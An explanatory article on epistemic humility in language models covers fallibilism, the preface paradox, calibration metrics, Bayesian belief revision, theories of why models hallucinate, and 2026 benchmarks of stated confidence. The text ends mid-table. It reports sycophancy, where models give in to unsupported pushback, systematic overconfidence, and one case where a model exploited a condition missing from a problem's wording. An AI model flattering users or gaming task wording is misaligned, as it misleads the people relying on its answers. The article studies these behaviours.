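# Epistemic humility in language models: how they respond to being told they are fallible, and whether they revise confident beliefs

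## What fallibilism asks of a language model

A language model is epistemically humble to the extent that it recognises the limits of what it knows, acts on them and communicates them, without understating what it does know. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Any of them will agree that it can be wrong when a user asks, but this does not show whether it is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, or whether a good argument is more likely than a bad one to change its answer.

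Fallibilism is the view that any of one's beliefs could be mistaken. It does not require giving up any particular belief. Here, a model believes a proposition if it endorses it, gives reasons for it and draws conclusions from it, and the word "belief" implies nothing about consciousness. Some writers use such terms more strictly. In *Computer Says*, an August 2026 editorial on medical AI, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma hold that AI systems cannot have knowledge or self-awareness and so cannot possess humility as a virtue. They add that a system's outputs can still follow a pattern consistent with humility, which observers can assess. For testing models, the two usages are nearly equivalent.

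### Fallibilism and scepticism

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "fallibilism" in the late nineteenth century. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he says that people learn about the world by examining a sample and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Because the unexamined part may be quite unlike the sample, this reasoning never yields absolute certainty, exactness or universality. He makes no exception for axioms that people claim to know without experience, since accepting those means taking them "at their own valuation".

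Peirce said that fallibilism does not require doubting that twice two is four, and that people can usually count accurately. But he thought no belief justified an unlimited stake. He argued that a rich man should not bet his whole fortune against one cent even on twice two being four, because he might be under hypnosis or briefly insane, and someone who made many millions of such bets would eventually lose one. For any truth of science, Peirce put the highest justified odds at about "a million of millions to one". A fallibilist can therefore hold a belief with 99.9999999999% confidence, and a model that answers "four" without a hedge such as "probably" is consistent with Peirce's view.

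Scepticism goes much further than fallibilism. According to the university textbook *What Do We Know?*, a global sceptic believes that it is impossible to know anything, even that one is awake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* (2005) defines fallibilism as the thesis that no belief can ever have a conclusive justification. It reports that some epistemologists think scepticism follows from this, but that most fallibilists are not sceptics. The inference also requires the premise that knowledge needs conclusive justification, which most fallibilists deny. In Rescher's account of scientific theories (*Fallibilism*, 1998), knowledge is available but always provisional. Philosophers still dispute whether fallibilism is completely separate from scepticism. *The Importance of Being Earnest*, a study of Peirce's attitude to scepticism, considers him a committed antisceptic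 but still examines how far his fallibilism is free of a sceptical outlook.

Peirce had given his own answer decades earlier in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), which attacks Descartes's view that philosophy should begin by doubting everything. Peirce called such doubt self-deception, because the doubter does not rest until he has recovered every belief he claimed to have dropped. He held that people really doubt a belief when they find a positive reason against it, and that one should not "pretend to doubt in philosophy what we do not doubt in our hearts". He thought disagreement could be such a reason, and that if disciplined and candid minds examine a theory carefully and refuse to accept it, its author ought to begin to doubt it.

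In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1962) argued that the idea of error implies the idea of an objective truth that one can fall short of. For example, people can still believe in justice after learning that judges get facts wrong, but they can hardly do so if they accept the theory that there are no facts to get wrong. Popper concluded that we have a duty to search persistently for our own errors through criticism and self-criticism. Saying that one is fallible does not fulfil that duty. For a language model, the equivalent would be checking a calculation, looking up a date, or answering "I don't know" (which researchers call abstention) when it cannot check.

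### The preface paradox

An author can believe every sentence in their book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, pointed out that authors say this in their prefaces, often sincerely. A writer whose earlier books contained errors has good reason to expect errors in the latest one. Yet the book's statements and the statement that at least one of them is false cannot all be true.

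Makinson's paper doesn't use probabilities, but they make the situation less strange. Suppose a model writes a long answer containing 100 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. So the model can be 98% confident of each claim and 87% confident that the answer contains an error. These confidence levels are consistent, because being confident of each claim doesn't require being confident that all of them are true.

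The 13% figure assumes that the claims are independent. If all 100 came from one source and were either all true or all false, the chance that everything is true would be 98%, though the expected number of errors would still be two. Peirce's 1868 essay says reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres more than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. The 13% applies to a conclusion that needs all 100 independent claims to be true, but not to one that several of them support separately.

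Makinson himself tentatively concluded, without appealing to probability, that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to make the set rational, though the argument gives no basis for choosing which ones. Someone who treats belief as all-or-nothing can't avoid this problem, whereas someone who holds beliefs by degree can leave all 100 claims at 98% and look for the two likely errors.

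### Admitting fallibility, doubting a claim, revising it

A second answer might also make 100 claims, with 90 almost certain and ten only 80% likely to be true. The expected number of errors is again two, and the chance that every claim is true is about 11%, close to the first answer's 13%. Both answers deserve the same warning at the top, "this may contain mistakes". But if the model marks the ten doubtful claims in the second answer, the reader can check those and be nearly finished. These marks express particular doubt, meaning lower confidence in one claim than in another, and they give the reader nearly all the usable information, whereas the warning is only a general admission of fallibility.

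Peirce wrote in *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* that men of action readily grant that all opinions are fallible, but "they will always make exception of their own". A language model can show the same pattern, though not out of pride, when it produces a sincere-sounding paragraph on the limits of AI and then gives a wrong date without hedging.

Belief revision means changing an endorsed answer, or the confidence in it, after an argument, an objection or new evidence. A model can doubt a claim but never revise it because nobody offers a reason to, and it can also drop a claim it had no cause to doubt. The dissertation *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism* (2000) gives every fallibilist truth claim the form "I believe that x, but I could be wrong about x". A speaker can correctly say this about a claim held with 55% or 99.9% confidence, without indicating what would change their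 mind. Tests of humility that only collect such sentences therefore measure very little.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Over many repetitions the model learns a lot about the world, because facts help it predict sentences about them.

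Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. DeVilling argues that raters prefer fluent, confident answers to honest uncertainty, so models trained this way learn to sound sure. His essay relies on other people's findings rather than new measurements, and other parts of training can also create incentives to guess.

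A language model's "confidence" can refer to two quantities. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to a possible next piece of text. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, in words or as a percentage. Suppose a user asks a yes/no question, and the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to the token "Yes" and 0.38 to "No". It answers "Yes", and when the user asks how sure it is, it answers "95%". The model generated that figure by predicting which number would come next in such a conversation, and nothing in this process forces the figure to match the 0.62.

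Token probability is also a flawed measure of belief, because it applies to each wording of an answer separately. A model asked who built the first practical steam engine may split its probability among "Newcomen", "Thomas Newcomen" and "It was Thomas Newcomen". Each wording then gets a low probability even if the model almost never names anyone else.

### Three measures on ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. These are separate skills. For example, suppose three models answer the same ten questions, each gets seven right, and they differ only in the confidence they state.

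| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Model C | 90% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.019 | 1 |

The calibration error is the average gap between average confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Model A has a single group, with confidence 70% and accuracy 70%, so its error is zero. Model B has a group of seven with a gap of 5 points (95% against 100%) and a group of three with a gap of 85 points (85% against 0%). Its error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. If all answers above 80% confidence were in one group, model B's error would be 0.22.

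The Brier score is the average of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for each answer, so lower is better. Model A scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would score 0.25. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and it rewards a model for reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right.

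AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Here there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Model A has equal confidence in both answers in every pair, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. Models B and C have higher confidence in the right answer in every pair, so they score 1.

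Model A is perfect by calibration error and beats model C, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust because it gives all ten the same confidence. Model B's confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but the wrong ones still get 85%. A and B have almost equal Brier scores despite these opposite faults. A developer who knows how model B's scores relate to its accuracy can rescale them, turning 85% into something low. Rescaling can't help model A, because all its answers have the same score. If all three models abstained whenever their confidence fell below 50%, model C would give seven answers, all correct, while A and B would give all ten.

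All three measures also depend on somebody seeing the model's confidence. DeVilling imagines a model that assigns 70% to each of 50 trivia answers, gets exactly 35 right, and words every answer as "The answer is X". The model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who trusts its wording is wrong 30% of the time. Starke and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that overly cautious output when certainty is very high may mislead a doctor as much as unwarranted assurance does.

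### How far one objection should move a belief

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a disagreement is worth. Take a model that answers 1,000 yes/no questions at 90% confidence and is calibrated, so that 900 of its answers are right. An adviser answers the same questions. The adviser is right 70% of the time, and the adviser's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. The adviser will contradict the model on 30% of the 900 right answers, which is 270, and on 70% of the 100 wrong ones, which is 70. Of the 340 answers in dispute, the model is right about 270, or 79%. For a single question the calculation is

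0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

So the model should lower its confidence from 90% to about 79% and keep its answer. If a second independent adviser of the same quality also disagreed, its confidence should fall to 62%. A third such disagreement would lower it to 41%, at which point the model should switch answers. If the first adviser only repeats the objection, the model's confidence should stay at 79%, because the repetition is not new evidence. If the first adviser had agreed, the model should have raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

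The same rule explains why Peirce cared about the small difference between near-certainty and certainty, which *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* compares to a mote in the eye. If the initial confidence is 1 instead of 0.9, the formula returns 1 whatever the adviser says. At odds of a million million to one, Peirce's ceiling, 33 independent dissenters as reliable as this adviser would be enough to bring confidence below one half.

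Popper would have rejected this use of probability for scientific theories, because he denied that anyone can establish a conjecture even as "probable" in the mathematical sense. His objection has less force for large batches of questions with known answers, since 90% then simply means that nine in ten such answers are right.

A model can depart from the 79% in two directions, through stubbornness or capitulation. Stubbornness is failing to revise when there is good reason to. In the example, a stubborn model loses no accuracy, because its original answer was the better bet, but it goes on claiming 90% confidence in disputed answers of which only 79% are true. Stubbornness does more harm when the adviser is right 95% of the time, because the model then keeps answers that have only a 32% chance of being correct. Capitulation is giving way without good reason. A model that switched to the 70%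 adviser's answer at every disagreement would be right in 70 of the 340 disputes, and its overall accuracy would fall from 90% to the adviser's 70%.

Averages can hide both faults. Suppose a model ignored the adviser in 86% of disputes and dropped from 90% confidence in its answer to 10% in the other 14%. Its average confidence after an objection would be about 79%, the value Bayes' theorem gives, but it would not have responded correctly to any of the objections. An experiment that records only whether the answer changed would also miss the difference between a model that lowered its confidence to 79% and one that stayed at 90%, because both would keep their answer.

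The adviser in the example deserved to be taken seriously because they had worked on the question independently and had a track record. Much of the disagreement that assistants encounter has neither kind of support. A user writes "Are you sure?" or "I think that's wrong" and gives no reason. Disagreement that brings no new evidence is called pushback, and it should barely change a well-founded belief. Models that give in to it may be accused of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is one possible cause, but the model may instead overestimate how much the user knows.

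A single conversation rarely shows whether a model withdrew an answer for a good reason or would have given in to any objection. DeVilling reports an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute. The user asked whether it was sure and remarked that it had no real-time access. The model apologised and withdrew the answer. It was right to do so, and the user had given it a reason. But a model that apologises to everyone would have produced the same words. Distinguishing the two requires an equally confident objection to a correct answer.

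## Theory: why models guess, and whether error is unavoidable

When a language model makes a guess that is plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. Models can do this even when told to answer only if they know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), describes giving DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asking for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The paper gives one explanation for why pre-training produces such errors and another for why post-training fails to remove them.

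### Writing valid text and recognising it

The first explanation compares two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. For the second task, imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

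rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

If we ignore abstention for now, a question about the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text has one valid answer and 364 errors. Nothing favours any date, so a well-trained model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule marks every date as an error. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, which makes up half the test, so its rate of mistakes is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then puts the model's error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is in fact wrong 364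 times in 365.

The model could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", but pre-training discourages it from saying this more often than its training text does. Suppose the text answers birthday questions with a date nine times in ten and with "I don't know" otherwise. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be 0.9. Pre-training tends to shrink δ because it adjusts the model to make the training text more probable, and whenever δ is above zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down by one factor would do that. So a base model (one that has had only pre-training) makes errors because it imitates its text well, even if the text contains no errors.

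Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of miscalibration, but it compares the model's probabilities with the frequency of text. Calibration in the sense used so far compares confidence with accuracy. An assistant that abstained whenever it was unsure could therefore have a large δ and still be perfectly calibrated about the answers it gave. The theorem constrains base models but does not establish how few errors an assistant could make.

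### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from patterns in its examples, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues adapt Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Even if the model remembers every fact it saw once, the number of those facts indicates how many others never appeared.

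The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is the share of one-off facts minus 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates, a 20% share and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. If every fact appears many times, as most country capitals do, the bound guarantees no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

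Some errors have other causes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, point out that invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models can also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it reads as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one. The share of one-off facts is therefore a floor for one type of error and can't predict how often a particular model will be wrong overall.

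These theorems also do not address what makes a statement true. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, they build on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala that defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead takes as given which statements are valid and which are errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text contains mistakes, which the paper predicts will push error rates higher.

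### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A second group of theorems covers all language models, whatever their training. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct output, and they count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. They list all the models of some class, including every stage of their training, and number them. They also number all possible questions. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, model 5 is wrong about question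 5 and every later one, so each model makes infinitely many errors. More data, a new architecture or a better prompt would not prevent these errors.

Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate*, argue from the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever stop. They conclude that people must learn to live with hallucinations. This summary relies on Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), who discuss the argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* and regard it as essentially another diagonal argument.

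Both arguments depend on strong assumptions. In the first, the truth is a function built to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that medicine or history has this structure. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, so the result carries over. This shows that a given model fails on some task, but it need not be a task anybody cares about. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the one correct output is something else, so even a person who declined to say whether an obscure program halts would be hallucinating.

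Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which every possible model violates the same standard of acceptable answers on infinitely many inputs, but argue that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from the 21st onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user will meet one only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that suitable training on enough good data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, if the designer knows something about how long the inputs will be. They conclude that frequent hallucinations in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit that the diagonal argument establishes. For birthdays, however,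 enough data means a training set that contains nearly every birthday anyone will ask about.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes another theorem, proved by Bastounis and colleagues (2024), about systems whose correctness on one wording of a task carries over to its paraphrases, such as "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?". Under this theorem, any such system that always answers will hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one within basic arithmetic. To avoid this, the system must compute, at least implicitly, when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar does not claim that current models are this consistent, or that declining to answer below some confidence threshold is equivalent to the computation the theorem requires.

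### What abstention costs

Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that anyone could build. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to give, for example, the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. OpenAI's web article on the same research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will still never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. A model can therefore avoid stating falsehoods, but no model can answer every question correctly, and the diagonal proofs support only the second claim.

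Abstaining to avoid errors reduces coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. The database system covers almost nothing, and a system that always abstains covers nothing. Kalai and colleagues measured a more useful case in their 2026 paper. They gave SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, to four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The paper reports both accuracy and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. The other shares are calculated from these by subtraction, so rounding may put them off by about a percentage point.

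| | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | No answer, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

GPT-5's right answers fell by 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30, which most users would consider a good trade. But it answered only 56% of the questions, down from 93%, and a quarter of those answers were still wrong, since a model can make the same mistake twice. Catching those errors would require a better signal of doubt or even more abstention. The lost right answers also count against the model's humility, because withholding them understates what it knows. The researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model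 is best.

### Grading that rewards a guess

A developer who looked only at the first column would reject the check for all four models. This kind of selection is the second half of Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A blind guess on a question with four options averages 0.25 points. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers keep selecting models that guess because they choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by such scores. Web search reduces the number of unknown answers, but when it finds nothing, guessing still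 scores higher on average than abstaining.

They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model picks up one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and it loses t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that its own formula and the 2026 paper correct.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same answer is worth +0.6 and the model should guess.

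| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering when 60% sure | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The less familiar part of the proposal is telling the model the penalty. If the threshold t is secret, a model that often abstains does best at some values and one that rarely abstains does best at others. If the question states t, the best policy at every value is to answer when the probability of being right exceeds t. Researchers can then check whether the model's behaviour matches its accuracy at each threshold, without asking it for a confidence percentage.

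The policy only works if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Overconfidence caused the same kind of loss in the SimpleQA experiment. When Kalai and colleagues repeated that experiment with the scoring rule stated in the prompt, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

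### How well the incentive account holds up

When the scoring rule was stated, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero came partly because the check there chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining. At a penalty of 1, the check also improved scores when the models were not told the penalty. So the penalty makes abstaining worthwhile, and stating it lets the same model be cautious in one test and guess freely in another.

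The experiment shows which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt the check, but it can't show that benchmark scores caused today's models to guess. Testing that would require developing models that differ only in the scores used to select them. The 2026 paper includes a suggestive comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so accuracy on such tests doesn't determine every release decision.

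Evidence about training comes closer to the causal claim. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to hallucinate about tools, for example by calling one that was unavailable, even though the training data contained no tools. Ravikumar thinks the reward, which was zero for anything except a matching number, taught a general habit of always producing an answer. He also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found across 20 datasets that training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, although this figure comes from only two pairs of models. Both results fit the idea that rewarding only right answers discourages abstention. But both concern the training reward, which a change to public leaderboards would affect only where developers also train on the benchmark. Ravikumar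 therefore calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. His paper is an argument and reports no new experiments.

Kalai and colleagues mention two limits of their proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that handles stated penalties well may still misjudge when to abstain in ordinary conversation. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out useful partial answers. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and informative reply to the question about Kalai's birthday.

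### Whether people prefer confident wording

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model guesses, but not why its guesses sound confident. On a multiple-choice test, "probably B" normally earns the same point as "B". DeVilling claims that human feedback rewards a confident tone, which would explain why models leave out the "probably".

His evidence for it is mainly indirect. He cites a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies for quality and empathy, but nobody separately assessed accuracy. People can therefore favour an answer without knowing whether it is correct, but the chatbot's confidence may not have influenced their preference. Work by Evans and colleagues (2021) is more relevant. DeVilling credits it with finding that rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but seem less helpful. A reward model trained on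 ratings of helpfulness would then give abstention a low score. Neither study tests the preference directly, which would require varying the confidence of the wording while keeping the content the same.

Measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with harm from post-training. OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But the charts don't cover how the model words its answers, and they can't separate the influence of raters from everything else in that stage. Kalai and colleagues also credit human feedback with reducing some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

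If both explanations are right, they need different fixes. Penalizing wrong answers could teach a model to abstain when it is 60% confident but still leave it stating answers as fact when it is 80% confident. To change how the model words those answers, developers would have to reward hedges that match its accuracy, either by instructing raters differently or by scoring the confidence it states.

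## Tests of stated confidence in current models

If grading and training reward guesses, models should guess often without saying that they are guessing. The simplest test is to ask a model many questions, have it estimate the chance that each answer is right, and compare those estimates with how often it was right. On one such test, the best models of early 2026 did about as well as a human volunteer. On another, a newer model gave itself at least a 50% chance on each of 87 problems but solved nine of them.

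### Two hundred multiple-choice questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a set of 200 questions called ConfidenceBench. Fifty questions test spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Fifty need precise arithmetic, and fifty need exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book. The last fifty are unknowable to anyone who wasn't there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers keep the questions private so that models can't train on them. Each model answered the whole set three times, choosing one of four options for each question and stating the probability that its choice was right.

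The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. The baseline is the score of a guesser who picks options at random and always states 25% confidence, which is 0.1875. The last column of the table shows what each model would score if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For a model that was right 76% of the time, this is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182.

| | Right answers | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
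|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last four models in the table and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the baseline. The baseline can be hard to beat because a random guesser is wrong three times in four, which makes its results easy to predict. A model that is right 69% of the time has less predictable results, and it would fall short of the baseline even if it stated exactly 69% for every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about what they would have by stating their average accuracy every time, so their percentages were of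 little use. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than that. It stated either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and the figures had little relation to its accuracy.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most right answers, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a very slightly better Brier score before rounding. Gemini's percentages improved its score by 0.040 compared with giving its average for every answer, while Opus's improved its score by 0.079, so Opus's percentages would have been more useful to a user deciding which answers to check.

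Both models beat the human tester by only 0.002, which is less than either model's variation between runs, so the comparison supports a tie at most. The tester was one volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question, and had the lowest calibration error (0.053).

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that. The wrong options may have been less plausible than the right ones, so a model could beat chance without knowing the answer. The prompt may also have led models to state 25%, because it defined 25 as a random guess among four options. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

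### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

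The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping the subject the same. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and guesses the age at which they died. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34%, while the correct figure was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, while the correct figure was 92%.

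Psychologists have long found this "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does. A model that always stated 85% confidence would be 25 points overconfident on a test where it was right 60% of the time, and 10 points underconfident on one where it was right 95% of the time. An average gap such as the nine points above therefore depends partly on which tests the researchers chose.

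The effect also appears in a more recent model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six companies' flagship models on finance questions that require linking facts from several documents, and five of them on a simpler quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the quiz right and stated an average confidence of 98%. Given only the relevant documents, it got 83% of the finance questions right and again stated an average of 98%, with at least 90% on every one of its 123 answers. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It was underconfident on the quiz, where it stated 89% and got 97% right. On the finance questions, when it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. But when it stated between 80% and 89%, only 13 of its 20 answers were right.

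Some of the measured overconfidence comes from grading errors. Sánchez, the sole author and an employee of the company Toryx, found that his automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". In a harder version of the test with irrelevant documents mixed in, of the six models' answers that were graded wrong, 72% had a stated confidence of at least 80%. After a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%. Confident errors are common under either grading, but the test has only 41 distinct finance questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

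### Predicting success on open problems

A mathematician would benefit from knowing which unsolved problems a model can solve before spending weeks on them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. On 12 August 2026, the model gave each one a probability of success. Over the next three weeks, the same family of models worked on all 100, using literature search, computation and separate copies of the model as reviewers.

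The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight had solutions before the forecasts, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and in two the model had exploited a condition missing from the wording. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87 problems, but it solved nine.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Expected solutions | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
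| 50–59% | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 12 | 1 |
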